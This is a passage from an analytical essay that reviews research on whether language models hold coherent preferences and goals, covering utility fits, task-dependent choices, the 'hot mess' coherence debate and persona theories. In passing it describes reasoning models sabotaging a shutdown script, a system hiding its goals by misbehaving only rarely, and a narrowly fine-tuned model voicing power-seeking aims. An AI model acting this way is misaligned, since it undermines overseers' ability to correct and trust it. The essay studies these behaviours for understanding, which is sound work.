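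So knowing how good a version of an outcome is helps predict what a model will choose, even though the model sometimes reverses two neighbouring rungs. Some of those reversals may happen because the rungs are not clearly different. The researchers checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the 146 candidate ladders, 9 passed outright, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers allowed the inconclusive ones to stay in.

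They also found that failures clustered by subject. When models answered without reasoning, 68% of curves passed on average for outcomes about life and species, but only 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. They suggest that this is because models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. That is plausible, but the three subjects have only eight ladders in total, and religion has one.

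*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that noise explains everything. It finds more cycles in models' choices than a single ranking plus random variation could produce, even when the prompt and the order of the options stay fixed. It also finds that several hidden rankings predict the choices better than one. These rankings resemble Lewis's two maps of Princeton, with preferences in place of beliefs. As with the maps, someone has to say in advance which one will apply.

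### Asking for a price

The next three studies change the question and check whether the model's earlier answers still predict its later ones. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), a model read a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and judged what that person would pay for flights, apartments or hotel rooms.

The model was asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as another. Suppose room A costs $200 and the model says the person would pay up to $240, while room B costs $260 and the model says the person would pay up to $330. A is then $40 below the person's limit and B is $70 below, so B's price could rise by $30 before the person stopped preferring it. If the model, asked directly, says B would have to become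 $10 cheaper to match A, that answer implies the person prefers A, which contradicts its earlier answers.

Ford and colleagues put 300 questions to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, and asked each question 15 times. No single set of dollar values could explain all of any model's answers. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking gave measurably different results in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons. Clear reversals were much rarer, at 2.1% to 12.5%. One kind of answer often predicted which offer the model would favour, but not by how much.

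The best-fitting values were typically wrong by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, but Ford and colleagues didn't run the same test on people. The models were also describing a customer's wants rather than choosing for themselves, so the results are better evidence about whether a model has one consistent picture of a customer than about whether it has goals of its own.

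### The reasons a model gives

Preferences can be stated, when someone is asked what they want, or revealed, when they are inferred from what someone chooses. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly measuring stated preferences, since the models were only asked which outcome they preferred. As a check, they also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far above chance with many paintings to choose from, but the utilities still failed to predict many answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, despite its accurate fits.

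Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reason a model gives for a choice with the reason its other choices suggest. For example, they asked models to choose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Every problem involved a trade-off between attributes. They tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning, and estimated the weight of each attribute from the choices on 400 problems.

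Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they tie on the rest. Efficacy contributes 1.2 in favour of A and safety contributes 1.6 in favour of B, so the model should choose B about 60% of the time, with safety as the main factor.

On 100 new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices, 17 percentage points more than counting the attributes on which each option was better. But the attribute a model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time. Some of those matches could be luck, because a model could name any attribute on which its chosen drug was better, and there are never more than three such attributes.

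When two attributes contribute almost equally, naming either is reasonable, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the stated reason is wrong. In the quarter of cases with the clearest driver, the mismatch rate was only 11.0%. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the fitted driver differed from the attribute the model had named, and tested the effect of removing each. Removing the fitted driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. These models' past choices are therefore a better guide to what they will do than their explanations are.

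### From questionnaires to games

In both of those studies, the new questions closely resembled the old ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* tested a larger change, from questionnaires to games with a partner. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B answered 15 sets of questions, adapted mainly from behavioural economics, about choices such as how to divide money with another person or whether to give some up for the environment. The same models then played three games in which their own earnings could conflict with the partner's, equality or the environment.

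In one of the games, each player gets 10 tokens a round and can put some into a common fund. Suppose each token in the fund returns 0.6 to the player who contributed it and 0.8 to the partner, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8. A player who cares only about its own earnings should keep the token. A player who weights both players' earnings equally values the contribution at half of −0.4 plus half of 0.8, or 0.2, and should contribute.

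All three models weighted their own and the partner's money about equally on the questionnaires but gave the partner's money almost no weight in the games. Their questionnaire answers also suggested much more concern for the environment than their choices in the games did. The gap remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning over several rounds doesn't fully explain it. In every game, the models took more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted.

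Preferences fitted in one game were more useful for predicting choices in another. The researchers gave the models 23 different sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted each model's preferences in one game, together with its tendencies to plan badly, repeat itself or choose at random, and used the result unchanged to predict its moves in a different game. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming that the model would pursue its instructed priorities perfectly. The comparison slightly favors the fitted preferences, since the models make mistakes that this assumption ignores. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't uniquely separate a model's preferences from its errors.

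This is the kind of success Ajayi and colleagues asked for, in which preferences inferred from one set of choices predict another. But this success depended on the games used. When the instructions were to care only about the environment, the fitted weight on the environment averaged 0.99 out of 1 in a game about preventing a shared loss, 0.88 in the common-fund game, and 0.42 in a third game, where both players drew on a shared resource that could run out.

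## The same model in different tasks and repeated runs

A model with the same instructions gave the environment different weight in different games. There are three ways to explain variation like this. The model may have one goal and act on it unreliably, as someone who prefers tea sometimes orders coffee. It may have one goal that requires different choices in different circumstances, as someone who wants to be comfortable wears a coat in January and shorts in July. Or it may have several goals that guide it in different situations, as different beliefs about Princeton guided Lewis.

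These accounts make different predictions. If the model is simply unreliable, its choices should vary about as much when a task is repeated as when the task is changed. If the model has one goal and pursues it differently as circumstances change, an observer who knows the goal should be able to predict how a new task will change the model's choices. If it has several goals, the observer has to learn separately what it chooses in each kind of task.

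### Five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had models choose between the same options while doing different writing tasks. The researchers told the model that it was writing a Reddit post, a news article, a school essay or a vlog script, gave it two options, and asked it to pick one as part of the task. In a neutral version, they only asked the question. The five models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices in total.

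About half of the choices were between two of 15 countries. Four of the six questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two were which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of tasks, for a total of 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

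The researchers also reran the experiment on Llama 70B with reworded prompts and with different sampling temperatures. Rewording made a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons and temperature in 8 of 150, which is little or no more than would be expected by chance. Changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60. The controls covered only one model and only the questions about countries, but for that model they are strong evidence against treating the variation as noise around a fixed preference.

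Some of the variation followed the same pattern in all five models. Relative to its own average, each favoured the Global South (broadly Africa, Latin America and most of Asia) more in vlogs and the Global North more in the neutral version, so someone who had seen this in four of the models could have predicted the direction of the change in the fifth. On the questions of taste, for example, Llama 70B ranked the average Northern country 2.7 places above the average Southern one in the neutral version, but only 0.7 places above it in vlogs.

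Changing the task seems to affect what a model says about facts as well as preferences, so some of the changes can't be changes of preference. Sixteen of the 50 comparisons about life expectancy were significant, including six of Claude's ten, even though a country's life expectancy doesn't depend on the task. The gap between North and South barely changed on the two factual questions, so the models were probably changing their answers mainly about countries that rank close together.

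### A stable order and unstable prices

For the rest of the study, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes based on those in *Utility Engineering*, including lives saved, money, animal welfare and the model's own shutdown. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each task. The broad ordering was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from each pair of tasks. Nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom throughout.

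The finer ordering was less stable. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death, and this held for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It held for two regions in vlogs and for none in the other three tasks.

Exchange rates between outcomes varied even more across tasks. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they compared the highest rate across the five tasks with the lowest. The median ratio of highest to lowest was 2.47 when averaged over the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 8B to 3.68 for Claude. The typical change between any two tasks was smaller, at 1.55-fold.

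An exchange rate can change a lot while behaviour changes little, especially when one of the utilities is close to zero. Suppose one outcome has a utility of 1 in every task, while another has 0.1 in news articles and 0.25 in vlogs, and all these utilities have a spread of 0.5. The exchange rate falls from 10 to 4, but the model still picks the better outcome 90% of the time in news articles and 86% of the time in vlogs. The change in a model's choices matters more for predicting what it will do than the change in the exchange rate.

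Some of the movement in exchange rates seems to arise while the model writes out its reasoning. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. When Qwen had to answer without reasoning, its median change in exchange rates dropped from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. But the choices between countries didn't follow this pattern. Llama 70B's choices differed between tasks in 41 of 60 comparisons without reasoning, and in 22 with it.

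### Writing for an audience

Someone hired to write both a news article and a vlog might praise different countries in each without changing their opinion of either country. Models may be doing the same. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expects. If only the guess changed, one goal, such as producing a text that suits its readers, could explain all five sets of choices.

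Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons about countries, and Llama 8B was the least sensitive, with 15. One would expect this if the models were adapting to their readers, since adapting well takes skill. But a more capable model's choices may also be less random, which would make the same shift easier to detect.

As with the goal of pleasing the user, someone must be able to say beforehand what would suit the readers. An experimenter could ask the model, in a separate conversation, which of two countries vlog viewers would rather hear praised, and use the answer to predict its choice when it writes a vlog. If this worked for every task, the observer would need only one goal and some beliefs about readers to predict the model's choices; otherwise, the observer would need a separate preference for each task.

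Trhlik and colleagues found little support for treating the neutral version as a measure of a model's true preferences. In that version, the models wrote formally and hedged more than in any other, and its utilities were further from the rest than those of any task except the Reddit post. A bare question seems to be another context that affects how a model responds.

### What a second preference costs

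Suppose a model picks option A 90% of the time in one context and 10% of the time in another, and the two contexts are equally common. Overall it picks A half the time, so an observer who attributes one fixed preference can do no better than a coin toss. An observer who attributes a different preference in each context gains

ln 2 + 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.37 nats per choice

which is as much as for the mouse that goes to the cheese nine times in ten.

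The extra preference, like an extra fragment of belief, has to improve the predictions by more than the penalty for making the description more complex. A common rule in statistics sets this penalty at half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each number added to the description. A fixed preference needs one number, the probability of picking A, while context-dependent preferences need one number per context.

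| Contexts | Choices | Gain in nats | Charge in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 37 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 400 | 147 | 596 |

With two contexts, the second preference saves many times more description length than it adds. But with 200 contexts and two choices in each, the list of preferences adds about four times as much length as it saves.

The penalty is only approximate, and it is too severe in the second case because it assumes plenty of data for each number, while here there are only two choices per number. A milder method starts each context by treating every possible preference as equally likely, then updates after the first choice. It predicts the second choice a little better than a coin toss does, and over 200 contexts it gains about 33 nats. Whether the long list gives any net gain therefore depends on how one penalizes its length.

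By either method, the list predicts nothing about context 201. A rule such as "the model picks A whenever its readers are experts" would predict the choice there. If the rule is right, two preferences are enough to achieve the full gain of 147 nats, with a penalty of 3 nats plus the nats needed to state the rule. Without a rule, recording which of two groups each of the 200 contexts belongs to takes ln 2 nats per context, or 139 nats in total, which is nearly all of the gain.

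The same arithmetic applies to the 50 outcomes. Giving each writing task its own utilities adds about 400 numbers to the description of a model, since every outcome needs an average and a spread in four more tasks. With 122,500 choices per model, the penalty is about 2,300 nats, or 0.019 nats per choice. An observer gains about that much by learning that a choice that looked even is really 60–40. Separate utilities may not gain this much on average, because most choices between a very good outcome and a very bad one come out the same in every task. Anyone could check this with the data Trhlik and colleagues have released.

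### Thirty attempts at one question

A model's behaviour can also vary when the task stays the same. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually ran models at least 30 times on each question and looked at how their mistakes varied. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. Their co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had proposed the hot mess hypothesis in 2023, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey in which one group ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence.

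The newer study divides a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how far its individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

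For coding tasks, the researchers score each test of a program as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the chatbot's program passes a single test in seven of ten runs. The average is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The total error is 0.30, and error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about risky behaviour, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. They did the research in the summer of 2025, with models far weaker than those of late 2026.

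In every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases. Averaging several answers also reduced it, because an average of ten answers has a tenth of the variance of a single answer.

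Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. From their results as a whole, Hägele and colleagues predicted that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable goal. Their example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

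### Why a better model can look messier

In the coding example, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. With one test and a pass rate of *p*, the total error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance divided by the total error is always *p*. A chatbot that repairs the program nine times in ten scores 0.9 and one that repairs it one time in ten scores 0.1, although they are equally easy to predict.

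Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a similar problem with the formula for multiple-choice questions. They made up sets of nine answers and scored them with the original study's code:

| How the nine answers fall on three options | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1 |
| Four right, the rest split three and two between the wrong options | 0.997 |
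| Three on each option | 0.94 |
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

When the most common answer is the right one, the formula counts nearly all of the error as variance. The measure therefore tends to rise as models become more accurate, even if they change their answers less often. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data on the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. This removes most of the evidence from language models for the claim that size makes behaviour less coherent.

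The result about reasoning length holds up better. Error-incoherence rose on the questions models reasoned about longest, even though they also make more mistakes on those questions, which by itself would tend to lower it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the rise may come from the questions, whichever model answers them, because a long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one can. If so, the result doesn't show that models lose track of their goals as they reason. It would still help a forecaster, who should be less confident about answers to questions that call for long reasoning.

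Other critics objected to the word "coherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM pointed out that a model with hardly any error can have high error-incoherence, while a broken one that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. In the comments, one of the study's researchers agreed that the word had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Another apologised for the study's hastily written blog post but defended the study, explaining that the measure describes only what a model's errors are made of. Hägele and colleagues revised the post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

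### Aiming at one thing and missing

A darts player who always aims at the bullseye, and whose throws scatter evenly around it, has no bias. All of the error is variance, so error-incoherence is 1, even though the player's goal never changes. Someone who throws blindfolded in the right general direction might also score 1. The two players differ in how closely their darts cluster, but dividing by the total error removes that difference from the score. A forecaster who knew that the first player was aiming at the bullseye would use how closely the darts cluster.

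Inconsistent errors are therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal. For example, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the error even as the networks' aim improved. The researchers interpreted this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

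An agent with a steady goal may also need to vary its behavior. A good poker player sometimes bluffs and sometimes folds with the same cards, because an opponent could exploit a fixed habit. RobertM had complained that the study rules out, by assumption, AI systems that hide their real goals. One of the researchers answered that such a system's errors would be measured as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. That would be true if the system misbehaved in most runs, but if it misbehaved in only one run out of ten to avoid attention, the pass-or-fail formula would give it an error-incoherence of 0.9.

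*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes ordinary ways an intact goal can produce erratic results. A coding agent may read what the user wants, then lose track of it over thousands of words of detailed requirements. Or it may never look up a fact it could have found in one step. The post contrasts these with cases where the model takes everything into account and still does the wrong thing, which would be a fault in its values. To test for lost information, it proposes repeating the important instruction just before the decision and seeing whether the model corrects itself. The author expects this to fix most failures on long tasks but hasn't tried it. The prediction fits Sen Sharma and colleagues' proposal that a model keeps rereading its instructions to work out what remains to be done.

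Tasks with many steps provide another kind of evidence, because an observer can see whether different runs reach the same result in different ways. By Bennett's standard, such variety is evidence of a goal, so an agent that finds the right answer by four different routes looks more goal-directed than one that always repeats the same steps.

Most of the variety in current agents doesn't seem to be of this kind. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by four models on 200 questions, with ten runs per question for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different action sequences per question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. When a model used at most two sequences on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Hard questions probably explain part of this difference, because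 they cause both more varied actions and more mistakes. Once the researchers controlled for difficulty, consistency no longer predicted Claude's accuracy, but Claude was so often both consistent and right that there was little variation to explain.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared 22 models on 108 tasks, with three runs each. In 58% of the tasks, successful runs by different models used strongly overlapping sets of tools, and the study attributes many failures to agents drifting from this usual path. We would expect this pattern if the agents had a steady aim but pursued it unreliably, though the overlap may also arise because many tasks leave only a few ways to succeed. Studies of this kind must ensure that the variation comes from the model and not from its surroundings. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does this by giving agents simulated tools that always return the same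 results.

### Questions with a clear answer

Even a perfectly coherent agent may answer a question differently on different occasions if the question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care about the answer. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which reasoning models often sabotaged a shutdown script instead of leaving a set of problems unfinished. The sabotage looked like a wish to survive, but later work found that it largely stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models had probably interpreted an unclear instruction differently from run to run.

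Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions meant to leave little room for either excuse. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours, and another what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. They put each question to a model 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They then measured the entropy of this sorting, which is zero when all 20 answers are compatible.

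The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged only 0.06 nats. That is about the result if three in ten questions had one stray answer out of 20 and the rest had none. These results are hard to compare directly with the earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently in nearly every run. For open-ended answers, Hägele and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. When Graham and colleagues grouped the answers in their own study by a similar method, they got an average of 6.3 groups per question, compared with 1.5 incompatible positions. Much of the apparent variation in free text may be different ways of saying compatible things.

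The new questions are easy in one respect, because by the researchers' own account, their idea of a clear answer largely matches what developers train models to say. They also concede that a low score doesn't show that a model is coherent. The models could decline to choose, which counts as a position like any other, whereas Trhlik and colleagues required their models to pick a country.

In a smaller experiment, Graham and colleagues separated variation between contexts from variation within one. They asked 20 mostly factual questions in three versions each, such as a plain version, one that offered a tip and one that made a threat. The total entropy of the answers is the average entropy within a version plus the extra entropy that appears when the versions are pooled. In the earlier example, where a model picks A 90% of the time in one context and 10% in the other, the total is 0.69 nats,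 of which 0.33 is variation within a context. The other 0.37 comes from the difference between contexts, and is exactly what an observer gains by attributing two preferences, one for each context.

For at least 17 of the 20 questions, the standard models gave compatible answers all 60 times they were asked. Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on a narrow set of bad examples gave very different results. One of these, trained on computer code with hidden security flaws, averaged about 0.89 nats on the 175 questions. When asked whether it had goals its developers didn't intend, it said in one run that it strove for maximum power and influence, and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place, even if that meant breaking rules. The extra training also lowered its score on a school mathematics test by 16 percentage points, so some of its inconsistency may be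 due to loss of ability.

Attributing a different goal to this model in each context would help very little, because most of the variation in its answers appeared across runs of an identical prompt. An observer who knew the full context still couldn't predict which goal the next run would express.

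## The chatbot character and the look-up table: whose goals, and is prediction enough

An interpreter could say that Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model has conflicting goals, or that each run is a separate agent with one consistent goal. The second description is tidier, but almost any system looks coherent if you divide it into small enough pieces. An interpretationist therefore needs a reason to divide a system in one place rather than another.

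### Twenty questions

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compared a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. On their account, words like "believes" and "wants" describe the character, and the model playing it need not share the character's goals. The comparison is imperfect because an actor has goals offstage, and they saw no reason to think the model does.

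They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has chosen one, but if the user goes back a step and asks for the answer again, it may name a different object that fits its earlier replies equally well. In a later paper, Shanahan describes models as role-playing a whole distribution of characters at once, some of which are ruled out as the conversation goes on.

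Rerunning a conversation from the same point is therefore a good way to find out how definite a character is. If a character has announced a plan and carries it out in every rerun, an observer can attribute that plan to it, but if the reruns differ, only a range of plans. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, the reasoning already written determined some of a model's later answers but not all of them.

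On this account, goals belong to a character that appears in one stretch of text and may never appear again. That makes it hard to predict the next conversation from what we learn about the character's goals.

### The shopping cart

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to something a little more permanent, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to it. A system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behavior as showing that belief, and Chalmers leaves open whether it is a real belief. An interpretationist would see little reason to distinguish quasi-beliefs from real ones.

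In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain why Chalmers concludes that the user is talking to a thread. The weights are a poor candidate because they don't change during a conversation, while whatever the user is talking to seems to learn things. They also produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no one set of beliefs and desires fits it all. The hardware is a poor candidate too, because a server may handle many conversations at once, and one conversation may move from New York to Texas between replies. The company may also switch to another model partway through. A thread survives changes of server and model because each new instance continues from the text of the conversation.

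Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks the moves between data centres show that a lasting conversation partner is an illusion. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays Chalmers's reply that an online shopping cart also runs on machines all over the world, and nobody concludes that the cart isn't real. This answers the point about hardware, but it can't show that a thread has goals, because a shopping cart has none. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains more generally that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and largely avoids the interesting questions about what we are interacting with.

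If attributions of beliefs and goals still hold after a change of model, that would be evidence for attributing them to the thread. If a user mentions a nut allergy to one model and its replacement leaves nuts out of a recipe, it is useful to say that the thread still believes the user has an allergy.

Beckmann and Butlin think that some attributions would no longer hold if another model took over partway through a text. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". A feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line, and then steered the line towards that ending. If another model took over after the opening words, "His hunger", it would have only the text to go on, so it would have to form its own plan and might end the line with "habit".

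They therefore prefer the instance to the thread. When Llama 3 70B chooses the 101st word-piece of a text, it can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier internal activity (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier positions). They argue that Birch is therefore wrong to say that only the transcript connects one step to the next. When the same model moves to a new server, it can rebuild almost exactly the same internal activity by rereading the transcript.

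### Aura and the assistant

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also favour instances in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), but for interpretationist reasons. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, they look for entities whose behaviour fits a simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They find the weights too inconsistent for this. An instance, they suggest, wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever its prompt tells it to pursue. This attribution is testable, as it should be. For example, it implies that an instance told to sell cars will try to sell them but won't lie about the mileage.

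It also seems to miss some behaviour. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe, after long conversations with a language model, that they have met a conscious being. He calls this character Aura. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, a simulated user gradually steered Qwen 3 32B into a similar character by asking it to focus on its own experience. Since no prompt gave the model Aura's goals, Beckmann and Butlin think an interpreter would predict its behaviour better by attributing a separate persona.

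Lu and colleagues also had three open models play 275 roles, including an analyst, a librarian and a ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. Four directions in that activity accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from roles resembling the usual assistant to fantastical ones. When the researchers kept Qwen's activity from moving far from the assistant end, the model stopped talking like Aura.

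Beckmann and Butlin look for regions that a model tends to settle into and resists leaving, because a few directions don't by themselves divide the roles into distinct characters. They find partial evidence for three such regions: the assistant, Aura, and an "evil" persona that can appear after narrow training on bad examples. Training on bad medical advice and training on risky extreme sports push models in nearly the same direction.

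They draw two views from this. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one persona does within one conversation, so a drift from the assistant to Aura replaces one mind with another. On the model-persona view, the mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produces a persona, and the same Aura returns whenever a conversation brings her out. They imagine a user who loses an account, opens a new one and coaxes the model back into the same character. Many people would say the user had partly recovered the old companion.

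In a small experiment, they edited Qwen's stored activity from its earlier turns in an Aura conversation, without changing the text. When they asked the unedited model "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited version always called itself a language model. A persona therefore persists partly through activity that isn't visible in the transcript.

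The "evil" persona is hard to reconcile with Graham and colleagues' results, because a model with one coherent character shouldn't give incompatible answers to the same prompt. Perhaps different runs produce different personas. With an open model, someone could test this by recording the internal activity just before each answer, using it to sort the runs by persona, and checking whether the answers within each group are compatible. If they weren't, the personas would be no more coherent than the model as a whole.

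### Choosing the unit that predicts best

An interpretationist might attribute goals to whichever unit gives the best predictions. Suppose a chatbot speaks as the assistant in 80% of conversations and as Aura in the rest, and each conversation includes a choice about whether to accept being shut down. The assistant accepts 90% of the time and Aura 10%, so the chatbot accepts 74% of the time overall.

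| Who has the preference | Average score per choice, in nats | Nats needed to say who is speaking | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | −0.57 | 0 | −0.57 |
| Each persona, identified from the earlier text | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Each persona, identified from the choice itself | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

In the last row, the interpreter attributes every acceptance to the assistant and every refusal to Aura. Both personas then look perfectly coherent, but specifying which one is speaking takes exactly as many nats as recording the choice itself. An interpreter therefore gains nothing by dividing up the system after seeing its choices. The boundaries have to depend on something the forecaster can know beforehand, such as where a conversation begins, what the model has written so far or its internal activity.

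This rules out some units but leaves several that are useful for different predictions. If you tell one instance that your dog is called Biscuit, only that instance will use the name. The persona is more useful for predicting how a new conversation about shutdown will go, and the weights are more useful for predicting whether the chatbot can read Finnish.

Some disagreements about how to count minds make no difference to predictions. Suppose two users each bring out Aura, and one tells her that the government won an election while the other tells her that it lost. On the instance-persona view, there are two minds with one belief each, while on the model-persona view, one mind holds both beliefs in separate branches, rather like Lewis's fragments. Both views always predict the same words, so Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius seems right here, though it didn't work for Jones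 and Brown. The count could still matter for the welfare of AI systems, one of Beckmann and Butlin's concerns, but predictions won't settle which count is right.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, add a rule for breaking such ties. In their example, Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, she as the Ruthless Queen and he as Cadenza, a bard. Callum can use what the Queen wants to predict that she will snap at Cadenza. He can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about how the Queen behaves. Keeling and Street prefer the description with two minds, those of the players, to the one that adds the two characters' minds, because it has fewer minds and still works when someone breaks character.

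They reach a different conclusion about chatbots, because they don't think there is a coherent player behind the character. The same weights can produce many characters, and several models may generate different replies in one conversation. So they attribute the beliefs and goals to the character, which emerges from the interaction between the user and the models.

By their own rule, this would change if someone found a goal of the model's that predicted how all its characters behave. One candidate is Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that a model may always be trying to please its user. If that goal predicted in advance when Aura would replace the assistant, and what each would do, the characters' separate goals would be as unnecessary as the Queen's.

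Keeling and Street also contrast chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man called Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If a second castaway made his own guesses about Wilson's thoughts, nothing the ball did would bring the two men's guesses together. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out. But agreement isn't enough, because two people could also agree about which beliefs and desires to attribute to Dennett's lectern. Attributing mental states to a chatbot still has to predict its behavior better than a fair baseline does, and Keeling and Street compare it mainly with hardware calculations that nobody could carry out. They admit that simpler explanations sometimes work equally well. If a user types "You are a pirate", the instruction alone may account for all the pirate clichés that follow.

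### Block's look-up table

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a character has goals if attributing them to it predicts its behavior well enough. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When the user types a line, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the next one. After the user replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. This machine could pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

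Block was writing about intelligence, but the argument also applies to goals. The machine might spend the hour producing pleas not to be switched off. Someone who assumed it wanted to survive would predict its replies well, even though it only looks up lines.

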